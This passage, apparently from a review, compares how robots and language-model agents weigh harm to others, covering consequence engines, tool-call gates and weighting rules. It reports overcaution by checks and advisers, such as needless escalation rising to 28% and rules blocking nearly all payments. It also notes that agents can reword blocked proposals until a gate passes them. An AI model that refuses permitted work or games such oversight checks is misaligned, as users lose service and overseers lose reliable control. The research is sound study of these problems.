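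On this definition, a course of action is acceptable if the others can explain everything they observe by behaviour they consider plausible for the agent. This is a narrow form of the judgement reading, because it tests whether an act fits expectations, not whether anyone approves of it. A knight known to everyone as a liar could lie acceptably, and so could a trusted knight if the others saw no sign of the lie. Felli and colleagues also leave open whether the Black Knight should drop his plan once he sees that it is unacceptable, so a designer who wants unacceptable plans blocked has to add that rule.

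### A robot that simulates the other's future

Winfield's group in Bristol built a check for the welfare reading and tested it on physical robots. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* outlines the basic design. The robot simulates its possible next actions internally and blocks the unsafe ones, and its ordinary controller then chooses among the rest.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) extended this to the safety of others in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They call the simulator a consequence engine. Every half second, it can simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead, and predict what will happen to the robot and anyone nearby. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

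| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Without the person's score, it would have turned left or stood still.

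In the experiments, a second small robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not detect. In every run, the first robot intercepted the second by driving close enough to trigger its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The first robot then continued to its own goal.

The researchers then added a third robot, so that two "people" approached the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs the robot rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save at least one, but it often started towards the first, detected the second, changed direction and reached neither. The engine restarted its evaluation every half second and kept no record of the rescue already under way.

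These robots relied on a tracking system in the room for everyone's position and on a laptop to run the simulation. The engine predicted where the others would end up by projecting their movement in a straight line, without any model of what they wanted.

The robot actually chose its actions by adding up weighted terms for its goal, its own danger and the danger to others, instead of using the if-then rule. The weights were chosen so that danger to others came first. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) report this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, and they rebuilt the check as a strict filter. The filter keeps only the actions that do the least harm to humans, and from those it keeps the ones that do the least harm to robots. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

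Dennis and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of another program. In their simulation, a robot and two people moved on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that nobody fell in if the robot knew they were in danger and had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Such proofs are an advantage of a separate check, although this one covers only a very small world that the robot perceives perfectly.

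### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to cancel a flight. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) presents JevAct, a gate between the agent's proposal and the tool. The agent proposes a message or a tool call, and a trigger selects for checking any call that changes records and any attempt to give up or pass the customer to a human.

In the check, program code looks up facts such as dates and amounts in the records, and a separate decision model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Another language model writes the code and the questions beforehand from the company's policy. To avoid acting on doubtful answers, the check on record changes counts an answer as "no" only if the decision model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. The gate commits a proposal that passes and discards one that fails, sending the agent feedback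 on what was wrong so that it can revise the proposal.

The researchers tested the gate on simulated customer service. In telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by 16.9 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. In airline tasks, the share rose for four models and fell for two. The researchers also tested parts of the gate separately on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task.

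| Version of the gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |
| Program code only | 68.0% |
| Decision model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Send back every record change once, without checking it | 50.0% |

The check's verdicts therefore mattered for GPT-4.1, and a second chance alone did not help. For gpt-oss-120b, however, sending back every record change worked as well as the full gate. The telecom gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

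*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and checks its inputs, tool calls and replies. The check begins by rating how badly an action does on several features. It multiplies each rating by the feature's importance, then divides the sum by the highest possible total to get a score. In one example, an email full of internal debugging output scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51. The limit for outgoing email is 0.50, so the check rejects the email.

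Actions that score above a lower threshold are then checked against a set of ranked norms. Each norm has one of 14 levels, with ethics at the top and law below it, and a strength of "required", "ought" or "indifferent". Higher-level norms override lower-level ones, and within a level the stronger norm takes precedence. For example, a legal requirement to protect a customer's address would override a norm of etiquette about answering every question. A required ethical norm is absolute. Each verdict comes with a list of the rules that produced it, so an operator can see why an action was refused.

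Brady ran all 7,056 pairs of possible norms through the rules. Every pair produced a result, and that result was always the same for a given pair. The rule to disregard impossible demands settled half of the pairs. The test confirms that the rules are complete and consistent but, as Brady acknowledges, it does not show that they make an agent safer.

### Whose viewpoint the gates represent

These gates mostly represent a written policy or an operator. JevAct's questions come from company policy, and Springdrift's operator writes its norms. The gates take little account of the person affected. One of JevAct's questions is whether the customer confirmed a cancellation, and unsuitability for the recipient accounts for 12 of the debugging email's 64 points. But neither gate estimates how the customer would fare or what the recipient would think.

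The JevAct researchers labelled 260 tool calls and found 101 wrong, but 42 of those passed every compiled question. Those 42 mistakes concerned what the user had asked for, while the questions covered the policy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues more generally that current agents have no explicit model of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect and what they owe to each.

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) comes closest to representing an affected party's side. It tests language models on 600 situations drawn from accident reports and similar records, with the request in each worded four ways. The model must comply with the request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority. In one arrangement, three copies of the model advise a fourth. The first looks for breaches of policy, the second for hidden downstream harm, and the third for a need for outside oversight.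 The second copy's role comes close to the welfare reading, but it looks for harm in general and does not take any particular person's viewpoint.

### Refusing too much

The three advisers made the models more cautious and slightly less accurate. On average over eight models, needless escalation (escalating a request the model should have complied with or refused) rose from 3.79% to 28.27%, and accuracy fell from 59.13% to 55.48%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, needless escalation rose from about 7% to 56%. The average was about 16% when a single adviser asked all three questions, so dividing the questions among separate advisers seems to increase needless escalation. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the eight models were smaller or older ones and all three advisers look for reasons not to comply.

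The more cautious models with three advisers were also right more often when they did comply, about 84% of the time compared with 64% for the models on their own. Whether this justifies the extra escalations depends on how much more harm a wrong "yes" does than a needless delay.

A badly written rule can block nearly every action it checks. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates and replays recorded runs through them before use. One rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that an agent without a gate made in successful runs. The replay exposed the mistake, and the researchers fixed the rule. For airline tasks, the JevAct researchers switched off their check on giving up because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in runs that had otherwise succeeded. In Springdrift's 23-day trial with one operator, the checks rejected or marked for revision 37% of the 4,835 items they examined.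 Brady attributes this mainly to settings that were still changing.

Other checks make similar mistakes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a finding that formal monitors catch most attacks but also raise an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a trained guard for tool calls and reports a manual review of its 307 false alarms. In 43.6% of them, an agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose. A check that looks at what an action could do, but knows little about what it will do to anyone, is likely to make this mistake. A better model of the affected person might help, since someone who asked for a payment has no objection to it.

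### When every option harms someone

A veto with a fixed limit can rule out every useful action. If the workshop robot may not take any action for which the other's score is below −0.5, it cannot take the shortcut, take the detour or go slowly, and can only wait. But if the person at the bench needs the part the robot is carrying, waiting harms him too, and the robot has no permitted action left. Kampik and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method implies there is always an acceptable option.

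Winfield's rule avoids an empty list because it compares harms. Standing still scores 10 if the person then falls into the hole, and the robot takes whichever action scores lowest, even if that action causes a collision. The robot failed because the two harms were equal and it did not commit to either rescue. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a remedy from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing equal misery on both sides picks one at random and sticks to it. Sticking to the choice is probably the important part, since Winfield's robot could have saved one of the two if it had kept going.

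Winfield and colleagues added no such rule because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering convenience. Without the rule, however, convenience can still determine the choice. In the strict filter of 2015, if two rescues are equally good for the humans and the robots, the choice between them depends on the distance to the robot's goal.

An agent can also pass the decision to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard can allow a tool call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, including the full history of the exchange. This suits a disputed refund better than a person about to step into a hole, because the human may not respond in time.

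### After a refusal

A check can only judge the actions it is given. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that a similar consequence engine told a robot what not to do, rather than what to do, although the same engine could also interrupt a plan and set new goals. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* likewise allows a consequence engine to recommend new actions that would prevent an accident. An engine that does this is doing part of the planning. The robot in the 2014 trials could intercept the others only because its list of moves included places in their way. If every move on the list had led straight to its goal, even a perfect check could not have kept the others from falling.

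When a check cannot find a better action, the agent may still find one. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run when a tool call is blocked, but most of the other gates send the proposed action back to the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate with formally verified rules, allows a comparison of refusals with and without feedback. Agents completed 72.7% of customer-service tasks without the gate, 68.9% when it refused without comment, and 70.9% when it added feedback. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. None of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped was carried out, while agents without the gate carried out at least 33 forbidden calls.

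An agent that learns why the check blocked its action can correct the action, but it can also reword the proposal until it passes, much as the workshop robot hid the scratch by turning that side of the workpiece down. StepGuard's feedback prompts the agent to reflect but leaves out the guard's internal reasons. This makes rewording harder, and probably makes honest correction harder too.

JevAct limits the number of revisions so that the gate cannot hold up an agent forever. It sends back a change to the records at most twice, then carries out the third proposal without checking it, even if the agent is repeating a change that drew a serious objection.

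## Whether to weigh the two scores or let one forbid the action

The robot at the workshop door has four options, each with an own score and an other's score: the shortcut (10, −8), the detour (6, −1), going slowly (3, −0.7) and waiting (0, 0). If it gives the other's score a weight of w, the weighted sums are:

- shortcut: 10 − 18w
- detour: 6 − 7w
- going slowly: 3 − 3.7w
- waiting: 0

The shortcut has the highest sum when w is below 4/11 (about 0.36). The detour has the highest sum when w is between 4/11 and 6/7 (about 0.86). Above 6/7, the robot waits.

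A robot with a veto needs a limit instead of a weight. If it rejects every action for which the other's score is below −2, it rules out only the shortcut and takes the detour, which is the best remaining option for itself. A robot could also choose the option whose lower score is highest. The lower scores are −8, −1, −0.7 and 0, so it waits.

The designer usually sets w by hand, but the sympathy function recalculates it for every action. The designer also sets the limit of a veto or, as in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, writes the rules that replace it.

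### Doubling the person's scores

At w = 0.3, the shortcut scores 4.6 and the detour 3.9, so the robot takes the shortcut. If an engineer records the person's annoyance in units half the size, all the scores from the person's viewpoint double, although nobody in the workshop feels any differently. The shortcut's sum then falls to 2.2 and the detour's to 3.6, so the robot takes the detour.

A veto also depends on units, but only on those of the person's scores. If those scores were doubled, a limit of −2 would stand for a milder harm. Multiplying the robot's own scores by 100 would not change what the veto allows or which allowed action is best. The engineer therefore has to know how bad −2 is for the person, but not how many minutes of the robot's time it is worth.

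The robot that looks at the lower score has a different weakness. If the engineer adds 5 to all of the other's scores, each weighted sum rises by 5w, so a robot that uses the weighted sum makes the same choice as before. But the lower scores become −3, 4, 3 and 0, and the robot that had waited now takes the detour.

Economists call this the problem of comparing utilities between people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) separates two kinds of comparison. Adding people's utilities requires comparable *differences*, meaning that one unit is worth the same to each person. Helping whoever is worst off, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, requires comparable *levels*, because that person has to be identified first.

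The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential opponent of such comparisons. People can observe only their own minds, and many economists and philosophers have concluded that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is meaningless. Harsanyi replies that we do it all the time, for instance when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He writes the other person's utility as

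utility of person *i* in situation *A* = V(what *i* has in *A*, what *i* is like)

V stands for psychological laws that hold for everyone. If people were all alike, we could drop the second term and imagine ourselves in the other's place, which is self-projection. Because people differ, we also need to know something about the other person, as the second position holds. Harsanyi expects us to make serious mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others really enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art.

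His reply helps a robot compare two people at the bench. It helps much less with comparing the robot to either of them, because V describes human psychology and the robot's 10 is a number its designers chose. The comparison makes more sense if the 10 stands for somebody's interest, such as a workshop owner's interest in having the delivery made.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

Even if the units are comparable, the robot could still combine the scores in some other way than by adding them. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns choices between gambles as well as certain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three assumptions:

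1. The overall ranking of options, from better to worse, obeys the standard axioms of rational choice under risk.
2. Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking can be written as a sum of the individuals' utilities. This is a strong result because none of the assumptions involves addition. But it holds only if each individual's utility is on a suitable scale, and changing someone's scale has the same effect as changing their weight. The theorem therefore supports using a weighted sum but does not determine w.

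The main reply, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi shows how to add up utilities derived from choices between gambles, but not that these utilities measure well-being. Suppose the person at the bench is indifferent between a certain detour and a gamble with a 1-in-8 chance of the shortcut and a 7-in-8 chance that the robot waits. If waiting is 0 and the shortcut is −8, the detour must be −1. The shortcut is then rated eight times as bad as the detour, but he may find it only four times as unpleasant and also dislike taking chances.

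Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, so there was no established scale for him to get wrong. He proposed a way to make the idea precise and then asked what followed. In her view, the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. A designer still has to decide whether the robot should count the person's dislike of gambling as part of the harm.

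Peter Diamond and Sen also questioned the assumption that an overall ranking should obey the axioms of rational choice. If the robot must disturb one of two people, tossing a coin seems fairer than always disturbing the same one, but a weighted sum adds nothing for that fairness. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont questioned the third assumption, because people have authority over their tastes but not over the facts. The man who waved the robot through, for example, ranked the shortcut highly only because he hadn't noticed his lamp cable and so was wrong about what would happen.

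### The option that no weight selects

Going slowly never has the highest weighted sum. It beats the detour only when w is above 0.91, and at those weights waiting beats both. It comes closest at w = 6/7, where it falls short by about 0.17. Yet no other option beats it on both scores, since the detour is worse for the person and waiting is worse for the robot. A robot that vetoes any action whose score for the person is below −0.8 rejects the shortcut and the detour, and goes slowly.

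The same thing happens in any problem with two or more objectives. An option belongs to the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. All four of the robot's options do. On a graph with the robot's own score on the horizontal axis and the other's score on the vertical axis, a straight line from waiting to the detour is at −0.5 where the own score is 3. Going slowly also has an own score of 3 but is below the line, at −0.7. Such an option lies in a dent in the front, and no weighted sum can select it. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits this result in reinforcement learning to work by Vamplew and colleagues from 2008.

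One alternative is the Chebyshev rule, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) defines as minimizing the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. For the robot, the ideal is an own score of 10 and an other's score of 0. At w = 0.9, the distances are:

| Option | Own shortfall × 0.1 | Other's shortfall × 0.9 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
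| Detour | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Going slowly | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Waiting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot goes slowly, and would do so at any w between about 0.88 and 0.93.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared a weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule in a game where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The game's front contains such a dent. Learners using the weighted sum struggled to find the solutions in the dent, while those using the Chebyshev rule found several but not all. Under both rules, learners lost some solutions they had found earlier. An algorithm that keeps track of the whole front found most of the solutions.

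### Averages and single crossings

A robot that can choose at random has less need to go slowly. If it takes the detour 70% of the time and otherwise waits, its own score averages 4.2 and the other's averages −0.7. This is better for the robot than going slowly and no worse for the person. Mixing options in this way fills in the dents. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a proof of this kind by Lu and colleagues to argue that weighted sums can find the whole front once all stationary policies are allowed. (A stationary policy uses the same rule, which may involve chance, every time it meets a situation.)

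Whether this answers the objection depends on what the person cares about. If small annoyances add up over a month, the average is the right measure. If he has a condition that flares up whenever the disturbance is worse than −0.8, the mixture sets it off on seven crossings in ten, while going slowly never does.

What the veto forbids also depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to each crossing. If the limit of −2 applies to the average, the robot can take the shortcut once in every seven crossings and the detour on the rest. This raises its own average from 6 to about 6.6 and keeps the other's at exactly −2. To prevent the shortcut, a designer has to apply the limit to each crossing.

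Limits are also harder to learn than weights. Q-learning can add up a weighted sum of rewards step by step, but it can't apply a limit on a total that way. Each detour by itself stays within a limit of −2, but three in one shift come to −3, so the robot has to remember what it has already done. Random outcomes make learning a limit harder still. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works through an example in which an agent must reach a threshold on one objective and otherwise save time. The agent compares average values, drops the action that misses the threshold and takes the fastest of the rest. The resulting policy is worse, on average, than another it could have followed.

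*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two more non-linear rules that could in theory reach the dents, but it also describes how they failed in practice.

### Putting one score first

A veto is a relaxed form of strict priority. Under strict priority for the other's score, the robot takes whatever is best for the person and uses its own score only to break ties. It therefore waits, even if moving would annoy the person only slightly. Thresholded lexicographic ordering, a method from 1998, instead treats all scores that reach a threshold as equally good. With a threshold of −2, the detour, going slowly and waiting are all acceptable for the person, so the robot picks the detour because it has the best score for the robot. If no option reaches the threshold, the robot can still take the one that comes closest.

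*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines such rules philosophically. It distinguishes contributory judgements, which count for or against an action, from the overall judgement of what to do. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, you act rightly overall, but the promise still counts against what you did, which explains why you feel you should apologize. In these terms, the robot's two scores are contributory judgements, and the combination rule gives the overall judgement.

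The distinction gives designers a reason to keep the scores apart for as long as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize a version of Pac-Man that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The reward it inferred mixed game points with penalties its designers intended as moral, so nobody could say which part of the reward was moral. They recommend a separate reward function for morality, but object that a single number provides only one kind of moral reason, whereas people recognize many, including promises and harm.

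They also doubt any fixed order of priority. The child's life outweighs the promise, but in another situation a promise may outweigh a smaller benefit to somebody else. A robot that always put the person's comfort first would wait at the door even if it were carrying a fire extinguisher to the next room. A weighted sum avoids this because a large enough score from the robot's own viewpoint can outweigh the person's score, but this also caused the problem with the rush order.

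### Weights that guarantee the ethical choice

A designer can also calculate how large the weight has to be. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define an ethical policy as one that breaks no norm and earns as much praise as possible. They want the agent to learn the ethical policy that is best for itself. Their algorithm finds the smallest weight that makes this policy the only optimal one.

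They illustrate it with an agent whose way to work is blocked by rubbish. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting another agent, or lose time by carrying it to a bin. Three policies are each optimal for some weight. The last column gives the weights on the ethical score when the agent's own score has a weight of 1.

| Policy | Own value | Ethical value | Optimal for ethical weights |
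|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish without regard for the other | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two rows are enough to find the weight. Using the bin lowers the agent's own score by 0.84 and raises the ethical value by 0.12, so the ethical weight must exceed 0.84 ÷ 0.12, or 7. As a share of the total, w must be above 7/8. An agent trained with a weight of 7.1 learned to use the bin.

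Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if an ethical policy is possible in a finite environment, there is always a weight w on the ethical score that makes the agent prefer an ethical policy. An unethical policy that is better for the agent scores higher than the ethical one when w is 0 and lower when w is 1, so the two score equally at some value in between. The designer needs a weight above the highest of these values across all such unethical policies.

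The algorithm calculates the weight, but the designer decides what the robot has to do by defining what counts as ethical. If the workshop robot's ethical score is the person's score, the ethical choice is to wait, and w must exceed 6/7. If a norm forbids only the shortcut, with a penalty of 1 for breaking it and nothing for the other options, the ethical choice is the detour. The penalty must then outweigh the 4 points the robot gains from the shortcut, so w must exceed 4/5.

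A weight large enough to guarantee that the robot follows the norm works like a veto only while the robot's own scores stay the same. When the rush order raises the robot's own score for the shortcut to 14, its gain from breaking the norm grows to 8, and w must exceed 8/9 (about 0.89) to rule the shortcut out. A robot with w still set to 0.85 would take the shortcut.

### Letting the viewpoints vote

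If nobody can find common units for the two scores, a voting rule can combine the two viewpoints. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) develops two such rules for agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, the degree of belief in it, whatever units it uses. The system's designer can set the credences or base them on a survey of the people affected. The viewpoints of the robot and the person at the bench could replace the theories, with w as the credence for the person's viewpoint.

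In Nash voting, each voter has a budget and learns to spend it on votes for or against actions. The agent multiplies each voter's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. In a single decision, each voter has an incentive to spend its whole budget on its favourite, so the voter with the higher credence wins. The workshop robot would take the shortcut when w is below 0.5 and wait when it is above, and would never choose the detour as a compromise.

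Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting, in which voters representing different ethical theories spend a budget to influence the agent's action, on a version of the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for a group of people, and the agent can do nothing, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. A utilitarian theory counts all harm and favours pushing the man. A deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, ranks pushing as the worst option, and favours doing nothing. Diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise, but the agents practically never chose it. They sometimes did if each voter had trained without knowing which opponent it would face. In a simpler dilemma, the number of people at risk affected the result only when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and the voters had reason to save part of their budget.

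Variance voting prevents such tactics by calculating each voter's votes from its actual scores. It divides each voter's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. For the four options, the standard deviation is about 3.7 for the robot's own scores and 3.2 for the person's. With equal credences, the detour wins with 1.31, ahead of going slowly with 0.59, the shortcut with 0.23 and waiting with 0. Doubling the person's scores also doubles their standard deviation, so these totals stay the same.

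But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the robot could also drive straight into the bench, with an own score of −5 and an other's score of −100. The standard deviation of the other's scores rises to about 39, so the difference between −8 and −1 counts for little. The shortcut now wins by 1.75 to 1.15. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same effect when they added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem. That action is never the best choice under either theory, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

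The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. A voting rule that doesn't use chance can't always both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides everything. Variance voting also amounts to a weighted sum with particular weights, so the robot would still never go slowly.

### A threshold for acting at all

All the rules so far pick the best of several options. Opong-Mensah (2020), in *Simulation of Human and Artificial Emotion (SHArE)*, instead describes an agent that decides whether to do one particular thing that may benefit itself, somebody else or both. It acts if

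M × (D × (1 + benefit to self) + K × benefit to other + cost of not acting) > cost of acting

D is the agent's general inclination for or against the action, K depends on the agent's relationship with the other party, and M scales the whole sum. The formula generalizes a psychological model of helpful behaviour by Keltner, Kogan and colleagues. Opong-Mensah presents the formula as theory, without an experiment.

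If M, D and K are all 1 and the cost of not acting is 0, the totals are 3 for the shortcut, 6 for the detour and 3.3 for going slowly. If acting has a cost of 2, all three pass. At 5, only the detour passes, and at 7, the robot stays where it is. The threshold therefore determines whether the robot acts, but choosing among routes that pass requires another rule.

It also differs from a veto because it applies to the combined total. If K falls to 0.5, perhaps because the person is a stranger, the shortcut's total rises to 7 and passes a threshold of 5. In this model, D belongs to the weights and biases the agent uses to decide, while K comes from the earlier stage, where the agent judges outcomes by its values. Whoever trains these two stages therefore sets D and K, perhaps without intending to.

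### An experiment that would separate the rules

We can infer little about the robot's rule from seeing it take the detour, because a weighted sum with w at 0.5, a veto at −2 and variance voting with equal credences all produce that detour. Comparing complete agents doesn't help much either if they also estimate the other's score in different ways. An experimenter could instead give every agent the same two lists of scores, change the lists one step at a time and see which agents change course. The table shows what each agent should do in the workshop.

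| Change to the scores | Weighted sum | Veto | Variance voting | Highest lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | Detour | Detour | Wait |
| Shortcut's own score raised to 14 | Shortcut | Detour | Detour | Wait |
| All other's scores divided by 4 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour | Wait |
| Option of driving into the bench added | Detour | Detour | Shortcut | Wait |
| 5 added to all other's scores | Detour | Detour | Detour | Detour |

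Every column is different, so these five runs would be enough to identify the rule. To learn which rule serves the other person best, the experimenter would also have to add errors to that person's scores and measure what happens to him.

The weighted sum and the veto should be vulnerable to different estimation errors. With w at 0.5, the weighted sum lets the robot wrongly take the shortcut if it estimates the harm at less than 5 instead of 8, while the veto allows this only if the estimate is 2 or less. But the veto also makes the robot give up a harmless detour if it overestimates the annoyance by slightly more than 1, while the weighted sum tolerates an error of up to 2.7. If most errors are small and most options are close to the limit, the veto will cause more needless delays. If the robot occasionally greatly underestimates a serious harm, the person is safer with the veto.

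## Whether people combine the two viewpoints in this way

Designers often support a scheme by pointing to human empathy. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, for example, appeals to the fear we feel for a tightrope walker. That fear is evidence of how people estimate another's situation, but it is little evidence of what they do with the estimate. Someone who feels it might weigh it against the pleasure of the show, or might refuse to watch however great the pleasure. To distinguish these responses, researchers have to vary the outcome of an act for each party and record what people choose.

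### Accepting or rejecting a payment

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, studied this using choices about money. They recruited men in pairs. One man in each pair made 180 decisions in a brain scanner while the other waited in a separate room. Each time, he saw a proposed payment for himself and one for his partner. If he rejected the proposal, the alternative was $50 each. One proposed payment was always above $50 and the other below, so he had to favour either himself or his partner. At the end, the researchers paid out one decision chosen at random. The 51 men in the analysis chose generously 21% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 0% to 61%.

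The researchers explain these choices with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists also use for simple choices that involve nobody else. In this model, the man gathers evidence from moment to moment instead of calculating a total once:

new evidence = old evidence + *a* × (own payment − 50) + *b* × (partner's payment − 50) + noise

He accepts the proposal when the evidence reaches an upper limit and rejects it when the evidence reaches a lower one. The limits can move closer together over time, so he eventually decides even if the options are almost equal.

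The fitted weights averaged 0.006 for *a* and 0.001 for *b*, which makes w about 0.14. A man with these weights should give up $1 only if his partner gains more than $6. Suppose a proposal pays him $30 and his partner $90. His loss contributes −0.12 and his partner's gain 0.04, so the evidence drifts towards rejection, but noise may still carry it to the upper limit.

Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's decisions and used it to predict the rest. Predicted and actual giving correlated at 0.94 across the men. Within each man, predicted and actual rates of accepting each type of proposal correlated at 0.88 on average. The brain scans were also consistent with the model. Activity in one set of brain areas rose with the man's own payment, activity in a largely different set rose with his partner's, and part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the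 brain, responded to both. The brain seems to score the two payments separately and combine the scores in that region.

The results are good evidence for a weighted sum, but the researchers compared it only with a more flexible weighted sum, not with a veto. At the average weights, a man needs just over $5 for himself to outweigh a loss of $30 to his partner, so the average man shows little sign of a veto. Some of the more generous men could have had one, because a man who refuses any proposal that leaves his partner below $20 behaves like a man with a high w until somebody offers him enough money. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to hold the partner's payment below $20 and keep raising the man's own, as the rush order did for the workshop robot.

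### Generosity by mistake

Because the evidence is noisy, people in this model sometimes choose the option they value less. If they care more about their own payment, most of these mistakes will be generous ones. Suppose a man values the selfish option more in 80 cases out of 100 and the generous option more in the other 20, and chooses wrongly one time in ten. He makes 8 generous mistakes and 2 selfish ones, so 31% of his 26 generous choices are mistakes, compared with about 3% of his 74 selfish ones.

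Hutcherson and colleagues used the weights they had fitted to each man to estimate that 49% of generous choices and 10% of selfish ones were mistakes. The model also implies that people who decide on less evidence will give more, even if they don't care more about others. Time pressure might have this effect, so an experiment in which hurried people give more does not show that they are generous by instinct.

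Generous choices also took slightly longer, at 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13. The model produces this delay because evidence for a generous choice tends to build up slowly in people who favour themselves, so the delay need not reflect time spent restraining a selfish impulse.

To test whether some generous choices were mistakes, the researchers had the computer reverse 40% of the decisions. A man who had been generous by mistake should be relieved to see his choice overturned. The part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to good outcomes responded more positively to reversals of generous choices than to reversals of selfish ones, even after the researchers accounted for the money each party received. The difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classed as mistakes.

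But a man who gave out of a sense of duty might also be glad to be excused. The model includes only the two payments, so it treats a dutiful choice as a mistake whenever the payments don't justify it. The 49% is therefore an estimate of how often a generous choice goes beyond what the fitted weights justify, for whatever reason.

### Weights that depend on the partner

The model predicted choices less well when a proposal required the man to make a sacrifice. The fit improved when Hutcherson and colleagues let the weights depend on who would receive more. When the man would get less than his partner, his own payment counted for more and his partner's for less. In *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism*, Hu, Konovalov and colleagues (2023) also treat inequality as part of the context that shapes altruistic choice.

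*A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* adds a term for fairness:

value = constant + *a* × own payment + *b* × partner's payment − *c* × (gap between the two payments)

Payments are measured relative to a default of $20 each. The constant allows for people who tend to accept or reject regardless of the amounts. The researchers estimate the constant and the weights separately for six kinds of partner, who differ in how deserving and how needy they are. The rule is still a weighted sum, but a designer copying it would need more than one w. The gap also describes the division itself rather than either party's score, as it did for the inequity-averse agents that cleaned the river.

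Instructions can shift the weights too. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* describes an experiment that asked people at different times to choose naturally, to focus on doing the right thing, or to think about their partner's feelings. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* found that people with a health goal gave healthiness more weight and taste less when choosing food. If social choices work the same way, a measured w partly reflects what the person had just been asked to think about.

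### Approving of oneself and of a partner

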